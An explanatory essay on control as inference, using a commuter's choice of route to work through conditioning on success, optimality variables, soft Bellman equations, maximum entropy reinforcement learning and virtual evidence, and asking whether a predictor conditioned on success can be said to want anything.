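# Control as inference: goals treated as evidence, and whether a predictor conditioned on success wants anything

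## What does it mean to treat a goal as evidence?

Planning as inference is a way of choosing actions by reasoning backwards from success. The planner supposes that the goal has been achieved, works out which actions probably led to it, and then takes one of them. Most planning methods in computer science instead score each available action by its probable results and select the one with the best score. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how machines learn from reward, Murphy (2025) traces several standard training algorithms to this backwards approach, along with some ways of drawing answers from language models.

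The idea goes back to early work on influence diagrams, which are graphical models of decision problems. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* describes how researchers replaced the utility function, which scores outcomes, with a random variable for a "success event" whose probability is proportional to the utility. A planner can then treat success like any other observation, fixing its value and computing the probabilities of everything else given that value.

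Treating a goal as evidence also raises a philosophical puzzle. A thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature, but people don't ordinarily call a goal evidence of anything. Most people would say that having a goal involves wanting something, which reading a thermometer does not.

### A commute in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Suppose a commuter has to catch the 8:15 train. Her *state* at any moment is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, such as where she is, what time it is, and whether her bicycle has a flat tyre. Her *actions* are the things she can do in that state, such as cycling or waiting for the bus. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, for example "cycle when it is dry, toss a coin when it rains". After each step she receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the step went, say minus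 1 for every minute on the road and plus 60 for boarding the train. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or over what remains of it. Here an episode runs from when she leaves her front door until the train departs, so a twenty-minute ride that ends with her boarding the train has a return of 40.

Reinforcement learning studies how to find a policy with a high expected return, often without knowing beforehand how the environment works. Murphy presents this aim as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. He multiplies later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1 so that distant rewards count for less, but in an episode of known length one can set the factor to 1, which removes the discount.

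From here on, the commuter gets a simpler reward of 1 if she catches the train and 0 if she misses it. Her expected return from an action is then the probability that she catches the train after taking that action.

### Conditioning on success

Suppose her diary covers 200 mornings. She cycled on 100 of them and caught the train 90 times. She took the bus on the other 100 and caught the train 30 times. Her *prior policy*, the distribution over actions before any goal is taken into account, therefore gives each action a probability of 0.5. Cycling succeeds with probability 0.9 and taking the bus with probability 0.3.

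Now tear out every page on which she missed the train. That leaves 120 pages, of which 90 mention the bicycle. *Conditioning* on a proposition means exactly this: drop the cases in which the proposition is false and rescale the rest so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The distribution that results is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule gives the same figure without the diary:

P(cycle | success) = P(success | cycle) × P(cycle) / P(success) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.75

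The bus has the remaining probability of 0.25. A commuter who chose her transport by drawing from this posterior would cycle three mornings in four, while one who maximised her expected return would cycle every morning.

The two procedures differ because the maximiser compares only the success rates, 0.9 for cycling and 0.3 for the bus, while the result of conditioning also depends on her past habits. Conditioning yields the share of successful mornings on which she cycled. If she had cycled on only one morning in ten, the posterior probability of cycling would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 0.25. The conditioned policy would then put her on the bus three times out of four, even though the bus usually fails, whereas the maximiser would still cycle. The conditioned policy also depends on the size of the advantage. With success rates of 0.90 and 0.89 and equal priors, the posterior is almost exactly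 even, while the maximiser still cycles every day.

Everyday planning usually calls for one answer, and a planner can get one by taking the most probable action in the posterior. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) sets up goal-based planning this way, treating actions as random variables under an uninformative prior, which favours no action over another. Under such a prior, the action that is most probable given the goal is also the one that makes the goal most probable. The commuter who takes the most probable action in her posterior therefore makes the same choice as the maximiser, though she would not under the lopsided prior of the last paragraph.

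Repeated conditioning also closes the gap. If the commuter adopts the posterior as her new habit and conditions that on success, the odds in favour of the bicycle triple each time: 3 to 1, then 9 to 1, then 27 to 1. In the limit she always cycles. So one round of conditioning improves on the prior policy, whatever that policy is. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) treats it this way, as a single update by Bayes' rule with no search for the best policy.

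### How far a policy has moved

To compare such steps one needs a measure of how far a distribution has moved. The usual one is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For two distributions q and p over actions it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) log (q(a) / p(a))

This quantity is the average, weighted by q, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability under q to its probability under p. It is zero when q and p agree everywhere and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the commuter's three policies compare as follows.

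| Policy | Cycles | Takes the bus | Catches the train | KL divergence from the prior policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Conditioned on success | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. It is infinite when measured from the prior policy to the maximiser, because the prior policy gives the bus some probability and the maximiser gives it none.

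With only two actions, the posterior can be calculated with simple arithmetic. Longer plans are harder because the number of possible state sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and exact conditioning must account for all of them. The standard workaround is *variational inference*, which searches a restricted family of easy-to-handle distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true posterior. The choice of family can change the answer. Suppose the commuter's family has only two members, "always cycle" and "always take the bus". Their divergences from her posterior are 0.29 and 1.39, so variational inference selects "always cycle", the maximiser's policy, even though the posterior gives some probability to both actions.

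### Three places for a goal

The goal of catching the train has to enter the calculation somewhere. It can enter in at least three places, and the choice among them affects what we say about wanting.

A goal is usually represented as a reward to be maximised. In *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, Solway and Botvinick divide the model in the standard problem into a transition function, which maps actions in given situations to outcomes, and a reward function, which assigns a value to each state of the world. The two can vary independently. If a commuter's office closes for the day, the value of boarding the train drops to nothing, but her estimate of how fast she cycles doesn't change.

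The planner can instead treat the goal as a condition, which it takes as true and reasons back from. Toussaint calls such goals "mental observations" of future events. In his example, a person walks past an advertisement for ice cream. The advertisement fixes the variable for eating ice cream in the person's model of the future, and inference fills in the steps that lead there from the street. Solway and Botvinick propose that the brain makes goal-directed decisions this way, by assuming that reward has occurred and finding the course of action that best explains it. Control as inference does the same with a numerical reward, using an invented yes-or-no "optimality variable" that is more likely to be "yes" when the reward is high. Assuming the goal doesn't change the model of the world. Cycling still gets the commuter to the train nine times in ten, and she only supposes that this morning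 is one of those nine.

Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour from neuroscience, puts the goal in a prior over what will happen. The commuter in this version starts out expecting to be on the 8:15. At ten to eight she is standing in her hall, which conflicts with that expectation, and she resolves the conflict by setting off. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write that control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the environment and adds the goal from outside, whereas active inference biases the model itself, so that it predicts the agent's preferences will come true.

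We can often express the same goal in different parts of a model. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes how to replace a reward function with a "preference distribution" over future states, in which the probability of a state grows with the exponential of its reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, notes that one can replace any non-uniform prior over actions with a uniform one and fold the difference into the reward. For the commuter, a habit of taking the bus and a small bonus for taking it would then produce the same posterior. One ought therefore to be cautious about inferring an agent's psychology directly from the equations.

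Moving the goal from one part of the model to another can change the objective, though. Millidge and colleagues wrote active inference and control as inference in one notation and found that their objectives differed by more than a relabelling. The version of active inference with the goal in the prior over observations has a term for information gain, so its agents seek informative observations. Control as inference lacks that term, and its agents explore by acting more randomly. In a variant of active inference with the goal in the likelihood (the probability of an observation in a given state), the objective matched that of control as inference exactly, provided that the agent in control as inference could observe the full state of its environment. The paper also raises other possibilities, such as a prior over expected reward, so the list of three places may be incomplete.

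### Belief, desire and the main question

The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, gives goals a role separate from beliefs. It holds that action requires both a belief and a desire, and that neither reduces to the other. Suppose a commuter and her flatmate both believe that the train leaves at 8:15 and that cycling is the surest way to catch it. She cycles to the station because she wants to catch the train, while he goes back to sleep because he doesn't. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, divides the theory into three claims: explaining why someone takes a means to an end requires both states, desires can't be reduced to beliefs, and only desires have motivational force. The paper uses "desire" broadly, for any favourable attitude towards something, including a considered judgement that an action would be right.

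Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs from desires by *direction of fit*: beliefs are supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match desires. The literal meaning of this metaphor is disputed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) notes, and so is the nature of desire itself. Still, it is easy to build a machine that shows the contrast. *Direction of fit*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a robot that shook hands with people and stored an expectation of how the handshake would go. One parameter set how far the robot revised that expectation in response to the other person's hand. At a high setting the robot gave way and the handshake was limp, while at a low setting it kept its expectation and forced the other person's hand to follow. The expectation worked like a belief at the high setting and like a desire at the low one.

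Reinforcement learning with a separate reward fits the Humean picture well because, as Junker and colleagues point out, it represents probabilities and values independently. An agent that acts only on optimistic expectations is a poor fit, since it contains only predictions. Junker and colleagues argue that a newer form of the predictive theory reintroduces desires by representing preferred outcomes separately from beliefs about the environment.

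The harder case is a *conditioned predictor*, a model trained to predict behaviour, which acts by predicting what somebody would do given success or a stated goal. It has a prior policy, which describes what people do, and it has partly learned, explicitly or not, which actions go with which results. When somebody conditions it on the task having succeeded, it produces actions that tend towards success. Does such a predictor want success, or has somebody only rewritten a goal as evidence?

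There is some case for saying that a predictor conditioned on success wants something, because the condition plays much of the role that Humeans give to desire. It selects among actions, and a different condition selects different ones. If we look only at the mornings in the commuter's diary when she arrived dry, for example, the bus may be the more likely choice. The facts about buses and bicycles stay the same when the condition changes, much as the flatmates share their beliefs but differ in what they want.

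A neighbour who sees the commuter on the platform at 8:14, however, might wonder how she got there. Knowing her habits, the neighbour gives the bicycle a probability of 0.75. This is the same number, reached by the same rule from the same evidence, yet the neighbour need not care whether she catches her train. If the calculation is the same in both cases, it cannot by itself make one of them a case of wanting. Toussaint says explicitly that acting requires the further assumption that a posterior favouring an action leads to the execution of that action. The neighbour's posterior has no such connection to action. The two answers disagree about whether adding the connection turns an inference about success into a desire for it, or whether any wanting belongs to the person who chose which event to suppose.

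## How does control as inference turn rewards into probabilities?

The commuter's diary recorded which mornings were successful, so she could condition on success directly. In most reinforcement learning tasks, the agent instead receives a numerical reward at each step, often with no clear line between success and failure. For these tasks, control as inference conditions on the optimality variable, an invented stand-in for success. The derivation in Levine's tutorial is simplest for a deterministic environment, where the current state and action determine the next state. In a random environment, the same steps make the agent too optimistic, and the method needs a correction.

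### From rewards to a posterior over trajectories

A *trajectory* is a whole sequence of states and actions, from the first step to the last step T. The model starts as a chain: the prior policy supplies an action in each state, and the action leads to the next state. Levine takes the prior policy to be uniform. Nothing in this chain represents a goal, so he attaches an optimality variable to every step. O_t equals 1 if step t counts as "optimal" and 0 if it doesn't, and he stipulates its probability:

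p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

A step with a reward of 0 is then certain to count as optimal. A reward of −1 gives a probability of 0.37, and a reward of −2 gives 0.14. A positive reward would give a value above 1, which can't be a probability, so the formula only works with rewards of zero or less. If rewards have an upper limit, they can be made to fit by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. When episodes have equal length, this changes every trajectory's total reward by the same amount, so the comparison between trajectories stays the same.

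The next move is to suppose that O equals 1 at every step. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that all its steps count as optimal. Once the states and actions are given, the optimality variables are independent of one another, so their probabilities multiply:

p(τ | O_1 = 1, …, O_T = 1) ∝ p(τ) × exp(r_1) × … × exp(r_T) = p(τ) × exp(r_1 + … + r_T)

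Control as inference uses the exponential because it converts a sum of rewards over time into a product, which is how the probabilities of independent events combine. With a uniform prior policy and a deterministic environment, p(τ) is the same for every trajectory that can occur from the starting state. The posterior probability of each of these trajectories then depends only on its total reward, and each unit of reward lost divides that probability by about 2.72.

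Suppose the commuter has three ways of getting to the station, each in two stages, and doesn't habitually favour any of them. The reward for each stage is 0 if it runs on time and −1 if it delays her by five minutes. She knows the delays in advance.

| Route | First stage | Second stage | Total reward | exp(total) | Posterior | Posterior with rewards multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
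| Bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.993 |
| Bus | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.007 |
| On foot | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.00005 |

The exponentials sum to 1.50, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior.

### Backward messages and soft values

In longer plans there are too many trajectories to list, but the chain structure allows a shortcut that starts at the last step and works backwards. Levine defines a *backward message* β_t(s, a) as the probability that every step from t onwards counts as optimal, given that the agent is in state s and takes action a. At the last step this is just exp(r(s, a)). For earlier steps, where action a leads to state s′,

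β_t(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) × β_{t+1}(s′)

β_t(s) = Σ_a p(a | s) β_t(s, a)

The second line averages over the actions of the prior policy, which gives a message for the state alone. Bayes' rule then yields the policy:

p(a | s, O_t = 1, …, O_T = 1) = p(a | s) β_t(s, a) / β_t(s)

Optimality at steps before t drops out, because the present state already contains everything about the past that affects the future.

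For the commuter, the messages at the second stage are 1 for the bicycle, 0.37 for the bus and 0.37 for walking. At the front door, the bicycle's message is still 1 and the bus's is still 0.37, because the bus loses nothing in its first stage, while walking's falls to 0.37 × 0.37 = 0.14. The average of the three is 0.50, so a commuter who picked a route at random would have an even chance of an "optimal" journey. Dividing each route's message by the sum of the three gives the posterior in the table. The calculation visits each state and action once per time step, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the plan.

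Taking logarithms of the messages shows how close this is to ordinary reinforcement learning. A *value function* V(s) normally gives the best expected return obtainable from state s, and Q(s, a) gives the best expected return after taking action a there. In a deterministic environment they satisfy the *Bellman equation*: Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus V(s′), and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) among the available actions. Levine sets Q(s, a) = log β(s, a) and V(s) = log β(s), and obtains

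Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

The first equation is the usual one. The second differs from the usual one only in using a log-sum-exp instead of the maximum, which is why V and Q are called *soft* value functions. It leaves out a constant from the uniform prior, the logarithm of the number of actions.

The log-sum-exp behaves like a maximum because exponentials exaggerate differences, so the largest Q dominates the sum. With n actions, the result lies between the largest Q and the largest Q plus log n, and it reaches the upper end only when all the actions are equally good. At the commuter's front door the Q-values are 0, −1 and −2, so the ordinary maximum is 0 and the soft maximum is 0.41. If all the rewards were five times as large, the soft maximum would be 0.007. Having several good actions available also raises a state's soft value, but not its ordinary value.

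### What the inferred policy optimises

A commuter who follows the posterior walks to the station about one morning in eleven, although she knows that cycling is faster. She is therefore not maximising her expected return. To find what she is maximising, Levine looks for the policy π whose trajectories have the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. In a deterministic environment, a trajectory's log-probability under π is the sum of log π(a_t | s_t), since only the actions are uncertain, and its log-probability under the posterior is the total reward minus a constant. Taking the average difference, reversing its sign and dropping the constant gives a quantity to maximise:

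E_π [ Σ_t ( r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ) ]

The average of −log π is the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and log n when n actions are equally likely. The inferred policy therefore maximises expected reward plus entropy, an objective called maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

The commuter example illustrates this. Cycling every day has an expected reward of 0 and an entropy of 0, for a total of 0. Choosing evenly among the three routes has an expected reward of −1 and an entropy of 1.10, for a total of 0.10. The posterior policy has an expected reward of −0.42 and an entropy of 0.83, for a total of 0.41. This is the highest total any policy can achieve, and it equals the soft value of her front door.

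The entropy of a policy over n actions is log n minus its KL divergence from the uniform policy, so the entropy bonus penalises moving away from a uniform prior. The objective is therefore a special case of *KL-regularised reinforcement learning*, which maximises expected reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a prior policy.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by 5 does not change which policy is best. In control as inference, it raises the probability of cycling from 0.67 to 0.993, because the rewards grow while the entropy term stays the same size. Many versions set this balance explicitly with a *temperature* α, which divides the rewards inside the exponential or, equivalently, multiplies the entropy term. As α falls towards zero, the policy approaches the ordinary reward-maximising policy.

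The entropy term can change behaviour in ways a designer may not intend. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives a small example with two actions. One ends the episode with a reward of 1. The other earns nothing and returns the agent to the same choice with probability ρ. A reward maximiser takes the first action immediately. The maximum entropy agent gets credit for every further random choice, so it has a reason to delay. Solving the soft Bellman equation for ρ = 0.9 gives a 0.22 probability of taking the reward on each visit, compared with 0.73 when ρ = 0. The agent still collects the reward in about three episodes out of four, but it takes longer.

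Tolpin avoids this by inferring a whole policy, where Levine's method infers a trajectory. He weights each deterministic policy by the exponential of its expected return and draws one, without using optimality variables. In the example, his agent chooses the rewarded action with probability 0.73 whatever the value of ρ, because it commits to one policy instead of choosing afresh at each visit. So the lingering comes from the random choice Levine's method makes at each visit, and one can treat planning as inference without that lingering.

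### Two ways of making a reward into a probability

Levine traces the link between inference and control to Rudolf Kalman, who described in 1960 how an algorithm for estimating hidden states could also solve certain control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Later researchers extended the idea in two ways, which differ in how they convert rewards into probabilities.

The older of the two uses the reward itself as a probability, without an exponential. In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) showed that a learning rule Hinton had proposed in 1989 corresponded to a form of *expectation-maximisation*, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between inferring hidden variables and adjusting a model's parameters to fit them. This let them prove that, under certain conditions, the rule always increases the mean return, even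 when it changes the parameters by a large amount.

Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, extended inference to plans with many steps. He treated actions as hidden variables with their own priors and computed their posterior given that the agent reaches a goal state within a specified number of steps. Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objected that the number of steps had to be chosen arbitrarily and that the most probable action sequence need not have the highest expected return.

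Their own method removes both problems. It scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and uses them as the probability of a single yes-or-no reward at the end of an episode. The episode's length is random, with longer episodes less probable in line with the discount factor γ. The probability of receiving the reward then equals (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return, so a policy that maximizes this probability also solves the original problem exactly, with no entropy term.

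The standard form of their algorithm repeatedly replaces the policy with the posterior over actions given reward, as the commuter did when she adopted each posterior as her new habit. Toussaint and Storkey preferred a faster update that immediately chooses the action with the highest probability of reward. They tested it on a maze of 100 by 100 cells, where each action had a 20% chance of a random result. In the states the agent was likely to visit, the faster update found the same policies as two standard algorithms, with fewer calls to the model of the maze. They warned against reading much into this difference, because it came from knowing the starting position, and the standard algorithms could be adapted to use that too.

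In 2012, Matthew Botvinick and Toussaint applied this line of work to cognitive science, as an account of how brains make decisions. Levine notes that their formulation also leaves out the exponential. He has a practical objection to many methods in this family, though not to Toussaint and Storkey's. The methods he objects to weight past actions by reward and fit a policy to the weighted sample. Suppose that the actions −1 and +1 both earn a high reward and 0 earns a low one. If the policy can have only one peak, the best fit puts it at 0, the worst action. This happens because these methods measure the KL divergence from the target to the policy. Reinforcement learning measures it from the policy to the target, which puts the peak at one of the good actions.

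Earlier work leading to Levine's derivation also exponentiates rewards. Emanuel Todorov formulated a class of such problems in 2006, and *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) presents a version in which an agent directly chooses the probabilities of its next state. The agent's cost at each step is the cost of its current state plus the KL divergence between its chosen probabilities and the "passive dynamics", which describe what would happen if it did nothing. In his simplest example, an agent can bias a fair coin, where heads costs 1 and tails costs 0. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27 rather than 0, because eliminating heads would add too much KL divergence. Conditioning on success gives the same probability to the worse of two equally likely trajectories with rewards of 0 and −1.

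Todorov's main contribution was to make the Bellman equation linear. The equation is hard to solve partly because it contains a maximum (or, with costs, a minimum). He removed this by rewriting the equation in terms of the exponential of the negative cost, which plays the same role as a backward message. On a map of the internet with 190,914 routers, his method computed shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard approach based on the Bellman equation. He had not yet thoroughly compared it with specialised shortest-path algorithms.

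In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009), Kappen, Gómez and Opper showed that the total cost in such problems is a KL divergence. The optimal behaviour is the passive dynamics multiplied by the exponential of the negative cost and rescaled to sum to 1. This made control an ordinary inference problem, so one could apply any existing approximate inference method to it. Kappen's 2005 method for continuous time is a limiting case of their framework.

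Levine's history also covers work by Brian Ziebart and by Konrad Rawlik and colleagues, including Toussaint. Ziebart, who set out his work at length in 2010, came to the model from the problem of learning reward functions from behaviour. His version attaches exp(r) directly to each state and action, without an optimality variable, and Levine shows that this is mathematically equivalent. Rawlik and colleagues solved a sequence of maximum entropy problems, each starting from the policy that solved the last. The sequence eventually reaches the policy with the highest expected reward, without scaling up the rewards.

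These researchers used "inference" to mean different things. Some computed the probability of each action, and others computed the single most probable plan. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compared the variants as variational problems in *What type of inference is planning?* and found that each weights the entropy terms differently. Planning in the ordinary sense has its own weights, which none of the usual types of inference shares. They concluded that the usual types are adequate only when the environment has little randomness.

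### What the recasting buys in practice

The best-known algorithms based on this framework are *soft Q-learning* and *soft actor-critic*, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2017 and 2018. Real problems have too many states to store a message for each, so soft actor-critic trains neural networks to approximate the messages. The critic network learns the soft Q-values by reducing the gap between its estimate and the reward plus the soft value of the next state. The actor network learns a policy that favours actions with high soft Q-values while keeping its entropy up. Standard algorithms need relatively little change to fit the framework. For example, Levine shows that methods that improve a policy by following its gradient only need to subtract log π(a | s) from the reward at each step.

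Levine says these algorithms are more stable, explore better, and produce policies that are good starting points for further training. In one experiment, Haarnoja and colleagues rewarded a four-legged robot for speed in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy that runs in one arbitrary direction, whereas the optimal maximum entropy policy runs in every direction with equal probability. A trainer who later wants the robot to run north can start from a policy that sometimes does so already.

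Tolpin (2026) still used the discrete version of soft actor-critic as a baseline for his own method on grid worlds, Blackjack and two planning benchmarks. But the probabilistic derivation doesn't determine how well an algorithm trains. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes reinforcement learning algorithms in general as brittle, sensitive to their settings and in need of a lot of data. In his simulations, exact dynamic programming generally matches or outperforms them where it is feasible.

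Treating control as inference also lets planners borrow methods from statistics. Kappen and colleagues tested this on a problem in which an agent builds a given tower by moving blocks one at a time between neighbouring positions. Exact inference worked for four blocks on four positions, but with six positions and eleven steps it needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. They then tried *belief propagation*, which passes messages repeatedly between neighbouring variables until the values settle. It found correct plans with four positions but failed to converge with more. The cluster variation method, a more elaborate related technique, found a correct plan in every run but took longer. *Probabilistic Planning with Sequential Monte Carlo Methods*, by Piche and colleagues, instead uses a sampling technique that simulates many possible futures, weights them and concentrates on the promising ones.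 This allows planning with continuous actions using a fixed amount of computation.

Work on message passing continues. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed a version of belief propagation for planning in environments whose states have many components. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, derived a message-passing scheme for active inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* applied variational planning to a grid world where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and must get through a locked door. Splitting the problem over time let the method handle an environment too large for earlier active inference methods that store probabilities in tables. The grid was eight by eight cells, which is still small compared with the problems on which researchers train neural networks.

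Planning infers actions from known rewards, but the same model can also be used for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from observed actions. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes both as queries to one probabilistic model, with inverse reinforcement learning inferring the model's parameters from the behaviour that planning would predict. In Levine's terms, inverse reinforcement learning assumes that O equalled 1 throughout the recorded behaviour and looks for the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. An algorithm starts with a guess, computes the resulting soft values and policy, adjusts the guess to make the observed choices more probable, and repeats. Researchers have used this approach to infer what people are trying to do, for example in robotic assistance and brain–computer interfaces, and to forecast how people will move. By 2026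 the subject was large enough that Rawat left it to a separate survey, written with John Rust.

The commuter's neighbour could run this query by hand. Suppose over 300 mornings he sees her cycle 200 times, take the bus 73 times and walk 27 times. The natural logarithm of 200/73 is about 1 and that of 200/27 is about 2, so he infers that the bus is worth 1 less to her than the bicycle, and walking 2 less. He can recover only the differences between rewards, since adding the same amount to all three would not change her choices. He also has to assume a temperature, because doubling both the rewards and the temperature would not change her behaviour. The method also requires her to sometimes choose the options she values less. If she cycled on all 300 mornings, he could conclude that she preferred the bicycle by a wide margin, but he could not tell how she ranked the bus against walking.

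## What kind of evidence is a success that nobody has observed?

When the commuter conditioned on her diary, every success she counted had happened. The optimality variable has no such record. No sensor measures it, and the planner sets it to 1 before the agent has taken a step. Ha, Park and colleagues (2020) call it "artificial" in *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control*. Models trained on recorded returns differ because somebody observed those returns.

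Levine compares the variable to the observations in a *hidden Markov model*, in which a chain of hidden states produces one observation per step. Suppose the line is disrupted one morning in five. The commuter can't see whether it is disrupted, but she can see the platform, which is packed on 80% of disrupted mornings and 20% of normal ones. A packed platform raises her probability of disruption from 0.2 to 0.5, and a half-empty one lowers it to 0.06. She doesn't know beforehand which she will find. If the platform were packed every morning for a month, she would start to doubt her figures.

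The optimality variable can't surprise anyone in this way. A commuter who picks at random among the bicycle, the bus and walking has a 0.50 chance of an "optimal" journey under the model. If a device reported the variable, it would read 0 on about half of her mornings, and the chance of ten 1s in a row would be about one in a thousand. The planner enters 1 every morning and never revises the model. The posterior always moves towards the bicycle, as she could have predicted before she started.

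Kobayashi and Yoshizawa (2021), in *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control*, are an exception because they use both values of the variable. They infer an optimal policy by setting it to 1 and a non-optimal policy by setting it to 0, then train a robot's policy to approach the trajectories of the optimal policy and avoid those of the non-optimal one. But they stipulate both values, so neither is a measurement.

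### How much the designer decides

Designers shift the rewards so that none is above zero, and they set the temperature, which amounts to choosing the scale of the rewards. We can see what each choice does by treating the commuter's whole journey as a single step with one optimality variable.

| Rewards for bicycle, bus, walking | Probability that O = 1 | Posterior if O = 1 | Posterior if O = 0 |
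|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, −2 | 0.50 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0, 0.42, 0.58 |
| −1, −2, −3 (shifted) | 0.18 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.26, 0.35, 0.39 |
| 0, −5, −10 (multiplied by 5) | 0.34 | 0.993, 0.007, 0.00005 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 |

The shift doesn't change the posterior that planners use, but it lowers the probability of an "optimal" journey from 0.50 to 0.18, so that probability means nothing on its own. The shift also changes what a 0 would imply about the bicycle. Planners can ignore this only because they never enter a 0. Kobayashi and Yoshizawa do, so the size of the shift matters to them. They don't know the right value in general, and they rescale their objective to remove it.

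Scaling the rewards changes the inferred policy, but centring them does not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020) mentions the two together as ways to prepare rewards for the formula. When the commuter multiplies her rewards by 5, the likelihood ratio between the bicycle and the bus rises from 2.7 to 148, though she has learned nothing about either. Nobody can measure this ratio, because the designer chose it, whereas a laboratory can measure the likelihood ratio of a medical test by trying it on patients whose diagnosis it already knows.

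Multiplying the rewards by 5 has the same effect as counting the same success five times, since exp(5r) is exp(r) to the fifth power. Counting a real reading five times would be a mistake.

Tolpin interprets the size of a reward difference as the strength of a preference, so on his view the scale does carry information. A small difference leaves the posterior spread out and a large one concentrates it. Multiplying the commuter's rewards by 5 then describes someone who minds delays more. If he is right, the number that sets the strength of the "evidence" describes what somebody wants and not anything about the journey.

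### Learning, supposing and weighting

Conditioning takes a proposition as true, but people do that for different reasons. By the diary's figures, the commuter cycles on half of all mornings. At 8:20 her flatmate gets a text from a friend on the train, saying that the commuter is on board. The flatmate has *learned* that she caught the train, so he gives this a probability of 1 from then on and raises his probability that she cycled from 0.5 to 0.75.

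At ten to eight, the commuter had *supposed* that she would catch the train. She did the same calculation and also got 0.75, but she kept her earlier beliefs. If she then takes the bicycle, she still gives herself a 0.9 chance of catching the train. She would turn down a bet that paid £1 if she caught it and cost £20 if she missed it, and she might bring money for a taxi. If she had learned that she would catch the train, she would accept the bet and leave the taxi money at home.

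*Virtual evidence*, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1988, deals with unreliable observations. Suppose the flatmate half hears a noise in the hall. The noise is three times as likely if the commuter is wheeling out her bicycle as it is if she is leaving for the bus, so he multiplies the odds on the bicycle by 3. *Reliable Uncertain Evidence Modeling in Bayesian Networks by Credal Networks* (2018) gives a general formula, which in the simplest case is

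P_λ(x) = λ(x) P(x) / Σ λ(x′) P(x′)

Here λ(x) is the probability of the observation if x is true. Only the ratios between the λ values matter, because a common factor cancels. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) explains that Pearl's method adds a yes-or-no variable to the model. The optimality variable is one such variable, and replacing λ with exp(r) gives the posterior of control as inference.

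*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) contrasts Pearl's method with an older rule by Richard Jeffrey, in which the evidence fixes the new probability directly. If the commuter cycled on only one morning in ten, the noise would raise the flatmate's probability for the bicycle to 0.25 under Pearl's method. Under Jeffrey's rule, if the noise left the flatmate 75% sure of the bicycle, the new probability would be 0.75 however often the commuter cycled. Control as inference follows Pearl, so a strong habit of taking the bus carries over into the posterior.

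The flatmate did hear something, whereas the planner receives not even a faint signal of success. Pearl's formula needs only the ratios, and it works equally well if someone has made them up. Setting O to 1 therefore uses the arithmetic of virtual evidence, but the planner is only supposing a success to find out which actions would go with it. The exponentials determine how strongly that supposition favours each action.

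An agent can suppose success in this way without believing in it, because it can still use its unchanged model of the world to predict how its chosen action will turn out. But this holds only if the agent takes nothing except its actions from the posterior. In a random environment, the posterior also covers chance events, and an agent that relies on that part of it acts as if it believed what it had only supposed.

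### Doing without the variable

Ziebart's equivalent version of the model has no optimality variable. It uses exp(r) as a *potential*, a non-negative weight that need not be a probability, so rewards can be positive. Levine calls the choice between the two versions a matter of notational convenience.

Without the variable, we can no longer interpret a backward message as the probability that the rest of the journey will count as optimal; it is a sum of weights. We also lose the reason for calling the goal "evidence", since the calculation now contains a model of what happens and a separate set of weights on it.

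We can still describe the weights as evidence if we divide them by the largest one and call the results the probabilities of some event. This works for any score with an upper limit. For example, a planner could score routes by the number of red front doors along them, then infer a route by treating success on that score as evidence. So we learn very little about a goal, or about the agent that has it, by showing that the goal can be written as evidence.

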